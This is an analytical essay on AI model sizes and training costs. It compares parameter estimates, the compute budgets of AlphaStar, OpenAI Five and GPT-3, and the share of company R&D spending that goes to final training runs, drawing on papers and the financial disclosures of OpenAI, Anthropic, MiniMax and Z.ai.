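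Erdil argued that leading models had become much smaller. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company had published a figure, so he worked from speed and price. OpenAI ran GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. It ran GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second and charged $30. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what it costs to run networks of different sizes on Nvidia's H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

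Erdil had firmer evidence from open models, because their developers had published the sizes and this part of his argument does not depend on guesses about prices. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored better than the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks. Erdil attributed the shift to smaller models partly to growing demand, which made it more economical to train small models for longer.

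If Erdil was right, models shrank for almost two years while training compute grew, so a forecaster who assumed that more compute meant a larger model would have got the direction of change in model size wrong. Erdil expected models to grow again. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

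### Model sizes in 2026

Growth has resumed among open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters. Most of the largest are now mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (not open) | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
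| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The figures for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), and those for the V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4*. The figures for the Kimi models come from two documents by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2* (2025) and the model card for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It uses 16 of its 896 experts on each token.

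Whether models have grown since 2020 depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only the active ones, those used for each token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but 41% fewer active ones. Kimi K2 has less than a fifth of GPT-3's active parameters, but its main training stage used 15.5 trillion tokens and about nine times as much compute as GPT-3's training, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token.

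Some recent improvements also did not need a larger model. In October 2026, Moonshot AI followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, which has the same total and active parameter counts. According to The Tribune, the company said it had used significantly more compute in post-training, the stages after a model first learns from text. K3.1 Pro could be counted as a new model or as a continuation of K3's training, and the choice affects how long the run appears to have lasted. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, before post-training, a model with at most 16 billion active parameters matched V4-Pro, which has 49 billion, partly because of better training data.

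Electronic Specifier reports that the consultancy Omdia found the parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. This is hard to reconcile with Erdil's tenfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 unless Omdia's series starts from a larger model than GPT-3. A trend in the largest models depends on a few data points, many of them guesses because the leading closed developers do not publish sizes.

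Some researchers have tried to estimate the sizes of closed models by testing them instead of guessing. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. A model cannot work out the founding year of a minor university by reasoning, so to answer correctly it must have stored the year, which takes parameters. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones from their scores. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters did.

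Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (90% range: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Few open models are large enough to check estimates above one trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Li attributes the estimate of only about 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, far below those for earlier Opus models, to such refusals.

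The first version of Li's paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In a forum critique, Benjamin and Lawrence found that its code had raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models most and flattened the fitted line between score and size, so a high score implied a far larger model. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrongly marked. After correcting both problems, they got 1.5 trillion, which they took as a sign of the method's fragility rather than as the true size. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions.

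In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated only a minimum size for each model, based on how well it continued passages from famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The minimum was correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested. His estimates for 21 closed models suggest that some developers greatly enlarged their models from one generation to the next, while others kept theirs below a certain size.

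These estimates are too imprecise to show whether Erdil's first forecast is correct. Li's 90% range for GPT-5 is 0.6 to 6.3 trillion parameters, so GPT-5 could have a third as many parameters as GPT-4 or more than three times as many.

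## AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GPT-3 compared

Estimates of the sizes of closed models can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Three projects from 2019 and 2020 need much less guesswork, because their developers published each model's size and most of what went into training it. They are AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program; OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five characters called heroes; and the language model GPT-3. Their training compute differed by a factor of about five, but GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as either game-playing program.

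Except for AlphaStar's training compute, which DeepMind did not report, the figures below come from the projects' own papers: *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) for AlphaStar, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) for OpenAI Five, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for GPT-3.

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | GPT-3 |
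|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 139 million | 159 million | 175 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | about 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| What the compute covers | 12 agents, playing and learning | One agent, learning only | One model |
| Training examples | Human games, then games between agents | Games against itself | 300 billion tokens of text |
| Batch size | 512 sequences of play | 1 to 3 million timesteps | 3.2 million tokens |
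| Training duration | 44 days | 180 days over ten months | Not published |

AlphaStar's compute has to come from its hardware. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, which have a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s. If they ran at a third of that speed, the total is

12 × 32 × 44 × 86,400 × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The utilisation is an assumption, and Cotra's figure of about 10^23 would correspond to half as much.

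OpenAI reported its compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI Five had used 770 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, when it beat the world champions.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. These agents were better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then improved them by reinforcement learning, in which they played against each other and learned from wins and losses.

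The simplest way to do this is self-play, where an agent plays against copies of itself. In StarCraft, the agent can cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, learning one that beats its previous strategy, then another that beats that, and eventually returning to the first. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a league of agents that also played against frozen copies of earlier agents. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 of these copies.

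Three "main agents" were meant to become the finished players, one for each of the game's three races (sides with different units). They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players, with the rest reserved mostly for opponents they had forgotten how to beat. The program chose past players with a probability proportional to

(1 − the agent's win rate against that player)^p

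With p = 2, for example, if an agent beat one player 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, it would meet the harder opponent 81 times as often as the easier one.

Of the other nine agents, three "main exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would defeat the whole league. Vinyals and colleagues tested the design in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of races. Agents trained by pure self-play were rated almost as high as those trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but they won only 46% of games against the past version that beat them most often, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

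The exploiters were therefore useful, but they did not make the finished model larger. Training them took three quarters of the league's compute. If the compute was spread evenly across the agents, training each main agent took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the total.

Most of AlphaStar's training compute did not go directly into learning. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each agent had 16,000 matches in progress at once, or 192,000 across the league. CPUs ran the game, using the equivalent of 4,200 cores per agent. Half of each agent's TPU devices chose moves and the other half updated the parameters. The finished agent needed only 55 million of its 139 million parameters to play and ran on a single consumer GPU.

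Google DeepMind (2019) said that the league started only from the imitation-trained agents and used no agents from earlier experiments. The 44 days therefore cover the whole league, but not the imitation stage or any of the work on previous versions.

### OpenAI Five's ten months of self-play

OpenAI Five learned without recorded human games. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, which protected it from forgetting how to beat them. In April 2019 it defeated the world champions, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI had simplified the game somewhat, for example by allowing only 17 of its 117 heroes.

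OpenAI enlarged its network before it beat the Dota 2 champions. The network had 43 million parameters when it started training in June 2018. In August 2018 OpenAI doubled the size of its LSTM, the part that remembers earlier events in a game, which raised the total to 157 million. The team made over twenty such changes, which it called "surgery", to add new observations and actions or to keep up with new versions of Dota 2, one of which arrived eight days before the match.

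Surgery transfers trained parameters into a network with a different shape while preserving the network's skill. When the team added a new observation, for instance, they set the parameters connected to that observation to zero. The new network behaved exactly like the old one at first, and training moved those parameters away from zero if the observation was useful. Doubling the LSTM was harder because its outputs feed back into it, so the team gave the new parameters random values too small to affect play noticeably.

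Berner and colleagues calculated that restarting training after every surgery might have taken 40 months instead of ten. But surgery makes it hard to say which training belongs to the final run. If the team had started again after five months, it would have used the same total compute, but the usual method, which counts only the final run, would have left out the first five months.

The published compute for OpenAI Five also covers only the chips that updated the parameters, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Chips that chose moves accounted for another 30%, processors that ran the games for 30%, and other overheads for 10%. Choosing a move requires only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the arithmetic needed to learn from it. If the network learned from each timestep once, including the compute used to choose moves would raise the total from 6.7 × 10^22 to about 9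 × 10^22 FLOP.

After the match, OpenAI trained the final design again from scratch. Training this agent, called Rerun, took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. Rerun used a fifth of the original's compute, even though the two networks were the same size and played the same game. But it benefited from what the team had learned during the first run, so its compute understates what the project needed from the start.

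### Larger batches, stale data and reused data

A run this large was too expensive to repeat for every experiment, so Berner and colleagues studied early training at an eighth of Rerun's scale. They rated agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where an agent that plays at random scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the higher-rated agent wins about 80% of games.

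Raising the batch size from 123,000 to 983,000 timesteps took eight times as many machines, and agents reached a score of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Reaching that score therefore took about three times as much compute. The researchers estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. The speed-up grew as agents improved, so the extra compute needed was probably smaller later in training. This fits the evidence that the critical batch size rises during a run. The large batches might also have done better if the researchers had tuned the learning rate for each size.

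Old data was a serious problem. A training game could take two hours, and in the early months OpenAI's machines sent in their data only when a game ended. By then the network had gone through thousands of training steps, and learning from the moves of such an outdated version was often useless or harmful. OpenAI changed the system to send data after about half a minute of play, then delayed the data on purpose to measure the effect of old data. A delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a project lasting months, slowed training significantly.

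Waiting for perfectly fresh data slowed training because it left machines idle. An agent trained that way needed about as many training steps to reach a score of 150 as one trained without waiting, but took nearly three times as long.

OpenAI also tested whether it could run fewer games and learn more from each. It cut the number of machines playing games to a half, a quarter and an eighth, while leaving the learning machines unchanged. Using the same data two or three times made training about half as fast. With an eighth of the machines, the learners used each piece of data about six times, and the agent seemed to stop improving at a score below 75. AlphaStar used its data twice, but with a method that partly corrects for moves chosen by older versions of the agent.

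These results explain why acting took such a large share of the budget. The learning machines needed a constant supply of new games, so OpenAI could not spend most of its money on learning.

### GPT-3's text

GPT-3 trained on text that people had already written, so it needed no machines to generate experience. Almost all of its 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP went into predicting tokens and adjusting one set of parameters. Training on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million took about 94,000 steps.

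GPT-3's training, often described as a single pass over the text, was only roughly that. OpenAI drew the 300 billion training tokens from collections that contained about 500 billion, and it used what it considered better text more often. The model trained on less than half of the web pages in the largest collection but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each. Based on the figures in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, training all seven took 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the full model. The smallest had 125 million parameters, slightly fewer than AlphaStar, and took 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI Five was only a little larger than this smallest version but used about 300 times as much compute.

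A bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training text. Surgery could not have fixed this, and the GPT-3 team decided that training the model again would cost too much, so they measured the effect of the overlap instead.

### Why the rule of six fits game agents poorly

One can try applying the rule of six to a game agent by counting steps of play instead of tokens. Each AlphaStar agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second on 16 devices. At a third of their peak speed, those devices performed 44 billion FLOP per step. The rule gives 0.83 billion FLOP per step, about a fiftieth as much.

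The main reason for the gap is probably that AlphaStar uses many of its parameters repeatedly within each step. It applies the same layers to every unit it can see, and a player may control hundreds. It also processes the map with convolutions, which reuse their parameters. Lower utilisation could explain some of the gap, but utilisation would have to be about 0.6% to explain all of it.

The rule works better for OpenAI Five, because 84% of its parameters are in the LSTM, which runs once per hero at each timestep. Rerun went through at least 56,000 versions, with 32 training steps per version, 983,040 timesteps per batch and five heroes per timestep. That makes 8.8 × 10^12 examples, and the rule then gives 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about two thirds of the published figure. Overlooking the five heroes would reduce the estimate to only an eighth of the published figure.

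Even a correct count of the compute used for learning excludes the compute used to choose moves and the processors that ran the games. OpenAI Five ran its games on between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores, which did no neural-network arithmetic but which OpenAI still had to pay for. A forecaster who assumed that the total cost of the machines all went to learning would overestimate the learning compute by a factor of about 3.3.

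### Similar compute and very different sizes

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of 123 milestone systems, treats compute as a measurable proxy for progress in the field. Compute would be a poor guide to model size here, because the three projects used similar amounts of it despite differing greatly in size. At 20 tokens per parameter, AlphaStar's compute implies a model with 41 billion parameters, nearly 300 times the actual number, and OpenAI Five's implies 24 billion, about 150 times the actual number. For GPT-3, a language model, the same method is off by a factor of only 3.4.

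The comparison does not show that size was the deciding factor, because the projects also differed in task, data and training method, and nobody trained a StarCraft agent with 175 billion parameters to see whether it would play better. There were also practical reasons for the difference in size. An agent that plays in real time has to choose moves quickly, and a larger network would have required more computation for every move in thousands of simultaneous games. GPT-3 had to answer factual questions from memory, and its accuracy on trivia rose steadily with size.

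Two language models make a closer comparison. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, has 355 million parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. One of the smaller GPT-3 models has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives estimates of their training compute that differ by only 12%, although the GPT-3 model is more than seven times as large. The two models also differed in training method, but they are much more alike than a language model and a game agent.

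Parameter count also exaggerates the gap between AlphaStar and GPT-3, because AlphaStar reuses its parameters heavily. If the estimate of 44 billion FLOP per learning step is right, a forward pass took about 15 billion FLOP. GPT-3 needs 350 billion FLOP per token, so it did about 24 times as much arithmetic per output as AlphaStar, with 1,260 times as many parameters. It did about 700 times as much arithmetic per output as OpenAI Five did for each hero.

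This matters because Cotra used AlphaStar as the benchmark for the largest training run of 2019. AlphaStar processed observations of the game about 2.7 times per second, so its network used roughly 4 × 10^10 FLOP per second of play. That is below the 10^11 to 10^12 that Cotra considered most plausible for a transformative model under the Lifetime Anchor. AlphaStar's lack of economic impact was therefore weak evidence about what a larger and more general model could do with the same compute. GPT-3 provided better evidence a year later, and it was not transformative either.

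## What company accounts show about salaries, experiments and final runs

The earlier $100 million example assumed that a company spent 30% of its money on staff and a fifth of its compute budget on the final run. Both shares were guesses. To improve on them, researchers can either reconstruct the cost of a single model from what its developer published, or start from the totals a company reports to its investors and estimate how much of that money went to final runs.

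### Renting, amortising and buying

Even the cost of the final training run depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, provides the most detailed public method for estimating this cost and covers both cases.

An owner still has the chips when the run ends, so Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts. This is called amortising. They assume that chips lose value because better ones keep appearing, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its price after one year. The formula is

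amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and the yearly rate of loss is 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). The value per chip includes a share of the server, which multiplies the bare chip's price by about 1.64, and a share of the network between servers, which adds another 23%. Electricity is an additional cost.

The $14 million run in the earlier example used 7 million chip-hours on 2,900 chips. If a bare chip costs $24,000, an installed one costs about $48,000, and the same run has these prices:

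| How the developer pays | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rents at $2 per chip-hour | $14 million |
| Owns the chips and amortises them | $12.5 million, plus electricity |
| Buys the chips for this run | $140 million |

Renting and owning cost about the same here because $2 is a low rent. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on published rental prices were, on average, about twice the amortised costs. They consider the rental figures too high for the largest developers, which mostly own their chips or negotiate private deals. Buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. For GPT-4, they estimate that the final run cost $40 million and the hardware it used cost $800 million.

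The purchase price is relevant to who can afford to enter the field, but it is a poor basis for estimating training compute. A forecaster who converted the $140 million above into FLOP at rental prices would overestimate the run's compute tenfold.

These estimates are imprecise. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a replica of GPT-3, implies that the final run cost $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortising method $0.7 million. Cottier and colleagues say the true amortised cost of a run on GPUs could be from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate.

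### Adding experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra). They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover experiments, failed runs, evaluation and fine-tuning.

That factor is based on a few cases. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The makers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used about 63% of their compute on smaller versions. According to one published estimate, experiments use half as much of Meta's AI infrastructure as training does, but the estimate counts some repeated runs as training.

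Staff costs needed more guesswork. The researchers counted the people whom each paper listed as contributors, assumed that a typical one spent 20% of their time on the project (with a range from 5% to 80%), and multiplied by typical pay in the industry. Including stock, the median was $330,000 a year. The results were:

| Share of development cost | Counting stock | Without stock |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
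| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and the researchers expect it to be unusually high. Google makes its own chips, which lowers the hardware cost, and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the number of contributors grew from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development grew from $4 million to $90 million. Total spending on salaries therefore seems to have grown along with compute, at least over that period.

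If hardware and energy make up 51% to 71% of the total cost, and the final run uses 1/2.2 of the compute, then the final run accounts for 23% to 32% of spending. The whole project would therefore cost three to four times as much as its final run. With the extreme values of the experiment factor, that multiple could range from 1.7 to 8.

These totals leave out the data centre building, its operating staff and the price of training data.

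### The dispute over the multiple

Cotra had expected a much larger multiple. In her 2020 report, she estimated that the full cost of a large deep-learning project was 10 to 100 times the cost of its final run, and she expected this to fall to 2 to 10 times as researchers changed how they worked.

Erdil later used the higher range to estimate investment in AI for a model of economic growth. That range implied that GPT-3 had cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that OpenAI did not have a billion dollars to spend on GPT-3, and recalled that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said the total was around $20 million.

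Gwern mainly argued that the right multiple depends on how a team develops its system. A large multiple makes sense if the team trains a full-scale system, learns from the mistakes and trains it again, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 agent. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a series of tiny models, used them to predict how a large one would perform, and then trained the large one once. According to Gwern, the final run took about 90% of the compute, the change Cotra expected had already happened, and a multiple of 2 or 3 was more sensible.

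The published runs fit that claim, since the final run accounts for 88% of the total for GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions. But a paper lists only the runs that worked, and Cottier and colleagues think failed runs and other experiments almost certainly made the real total higher.

Erdil replied that, as he understood Cotra, the main expense was researchers' time, not compute. At $200 an hour, $20 million would pay 100 people for about 120 working days each, which sounded too low to him even before adding the cost of compute. He added that a factor of three either way would make little difference to his own argument.

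We can check both positions against a 2022 reconstruction of GPT-3's costs. It estimates $12 million for the final run and $49 million for all the project's compute, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million for the latter. Even if all 25 people on the core team had worked eight hours a day for the project's full 92 days, they would have earned only $3.7 million at Erdil's rate. Adding these salaries to the compute brings the project's total to about $53 million, or 4.4 times the cost of its final run.

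Gwern's estimate was probably somewhat too low, and the range of 10 to 100 was much too high for GPT-3. Adding salaries could bring GPT-3's cost into that range only if the total also covered the years of research that came before it, including GPT-2 and the scaling experiments. There is a case for including that research, since OpenAI could not have built GPT-3 without it, but it also contributed to every later model.

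### Five costs for GPT-4

Estimates for GPT-4 differ even more, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run, hardware rented on a long contract | about $60 million |
| All experiments and training, amortised hardware | $90 million |
| Hardware bought outright, plus about a year of salaries and other running costs | about $500 million |
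| Purchase of the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

The last two rows conflict, because a total that includes the hardware purchase cannot be smaller than the purchase alone. The $500 million figure comes from a 2023 analysis that relied partly on OpenAI's reported spending and assumed cheaper hardware.

Most of the gap between $500 million and $60 million for GPT-4 is the difference between buying and renting, so dividing one by the other, which gives about 8, overstates the all-in multiple. If one amortises everything and assumes hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost, as Cottier and colleagues found across their four models, GPT-4 cost $140 million to $190 million, or 3.5 to 5 times as much as its final run.

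The 2023 analysis also used OpenAI's leaked projections for 2022, the year GPT-4 finished training. The company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things. Staff made up 16% of the total, a little below Cottier and colleagues' range for salaries without stock.

The largest figure in the table is 20 times the smallest. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, confusing the two would make an estimate of GPT-4's size wrong by a factor of 4.5.

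### How little of the research budget reaches final runs

Estimates for single projects suggest that the final run takes nearly half of the compute. The accounts of whole companies suggest much less.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also spent money on research compute, and was spreading that cost over several years at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, and so counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them as $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

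Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released up to the end of March 2025. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For most of the other models, it estimated the training FLOP and converted them into dollars. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

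The estimated cost of the GPT-4.5 run is uncertain, ranging from $130 million if every input is at its low end to $1.2 billion if every input is at its high end. But even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere would hold even if the estimate for the biggest run were far off.

In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spend on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later.

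| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%. This last figure is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes MiniMax's spending on video research. Z.ai's true share is probably lower than the table shows, because its figure covers only compute bought from other companies, not its own machines.

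Denain and Wu say the rest of the money pays for trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. They also consider whether companies behind the frontier can skip some of this work by copying what the leaders have found. If so, a follower should devote a larger share of its R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

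The shares of FLOP probably differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, while people debug code or wait between runs. If final runs achieve 30% utilisation and everything else achieves 15%, final runs that took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would account for about 18% of its FLOP.

The company figures support a multiple close to the low end of Cotra's original range. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on its final runs, excluding researchers' salaries. This does not refute Gwern's argument, which was about one project in 2020. A company's R&D also includes work on models that will appear years later and on ideas that fail, which an estimate for one project usually leaves out. But the company-wide multiple applies when a forecaster starts from a company's total spending.

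A company's total spending on R&D compute can rise while the compute used for its final training runs falls. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Yet it estimates that the final run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, far less than the billions above. It calculated this by multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train the model by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries.

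The training ran on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. If an installed H800 cost as much as the installed chip in the example above, the cluster cost about $99 million. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, DeepSeek's R&D compute cost $25 million to $58 million, including $5.6 million for final training.

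DeepSeek's reported cost is a reasonable figure for one training run, but you can infer almost nothing from it about what the company spent to be able to do that run. It should be compared with the cost of another model's final run, such as the $40 million to $60 million for GPT-4, rather than with OpenAI's annual budget.

### The cost of serving users

Compute for customers is a separate expense, and its share has moved in different directions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

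| Company and period | Compute bill | R&D | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 52% | at most 44% for paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | at most 27% for paying customers |

OpenAI's total for 2025 comes from press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the even split comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's figures probably understate how much its models are used, because Microsoft also runs them in its own products and pays for that compute itself.

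In 2024, about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending went to running models for users, 67% to research, experiments and unreleased models, and 7% to the final training runs of released models.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts that show OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Close to half of the costs were paid to Microsoft. A compute bill of $16 billion would be 47% of those costs. If half of that bill was for R&D, and final runs took a tenth of the R&D half, as in 2024, they made up little more than 2% of OpenAI's total costs. The tenth is an assumption for 2025, and GPT-5's lower compute suggests that the real share may have been smaller.

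### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 for a stock-market listing, gives a much fuller account of a frontier developer's spending than the earlier leaks did. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The compute figure also provides a check on the leaks, since press reports had put Anthropic's compute bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's, and $7.33 billion is 46% of OpenAI's $16 billion.

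Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Part of this split is the outlet's own estimate.

"Internal use" complicates the comparison with other companies. Anthropic's staff use Claude models in their own work, and the compute for that is inference, but it falls in the same category as training. A forecaster who treated the whole $5.93 billion as training compute would therefore count some inference as training and also take it as evidence of larger models.

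Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in those six months, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million. Its costs were therefore about $17 billion. Research, training and internal use accounted for at least 35% of that, serving paying customers for about 14%, and marketing and fees to sales partners for about $3 billion. That leaves roughly $5 billion, or about 30% of costs, for salaries, stock awards and everything else.

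That remainder is only an upper limit on staff costs. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September. Five billion dollars would be nearly a million dollars per person for half a year's work, so either stock awards were very large or the company spent much of the money on other things.

A company's spending can grow faster than its computing power. Anthropic's costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the resulting loss to compute the company rented at short notice. Anthropic says such compute usually costs more per unit than capacity it orders 12 to 18 months ahead. A forecaster who used one price per FLOP for the whole year would therefore overestimate how much computation the extra money bought.

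### Why the accounts have no line for a model

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost among them. The same chips may train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Its prospectus gives little information about the price of a training run. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes a warning that a run may last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, which is consistent with almost any estimate in this field.

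The problem is worse for developers inside larger companies. According to Epoch AI, about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the rest with other uses, such as recommendation systems. In mid-2025, Meta's chips were split about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, so neither company's capital spending is a usable guide to the size of its language models.

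Stock pay makes companies' costs harder to compare because its value depends on the share price. Two companies with equal numbers of researchers and chips can report quite different costs if investors value one more highly. Counting stock pay raised the staff share of costs in Cottier's four projects by about half.

A rise in the value of a company's convertible notes can distort its reported losses far more than staff costs do. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, not from spending. Treating the net loss as AI spending would overstate Anthropic's compute bill ninefold. Commitments are also a poor measure of spending so far, because the $895 billion that Anthropic had promised by the end of September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, pays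 for capacity that will arrive over many years.

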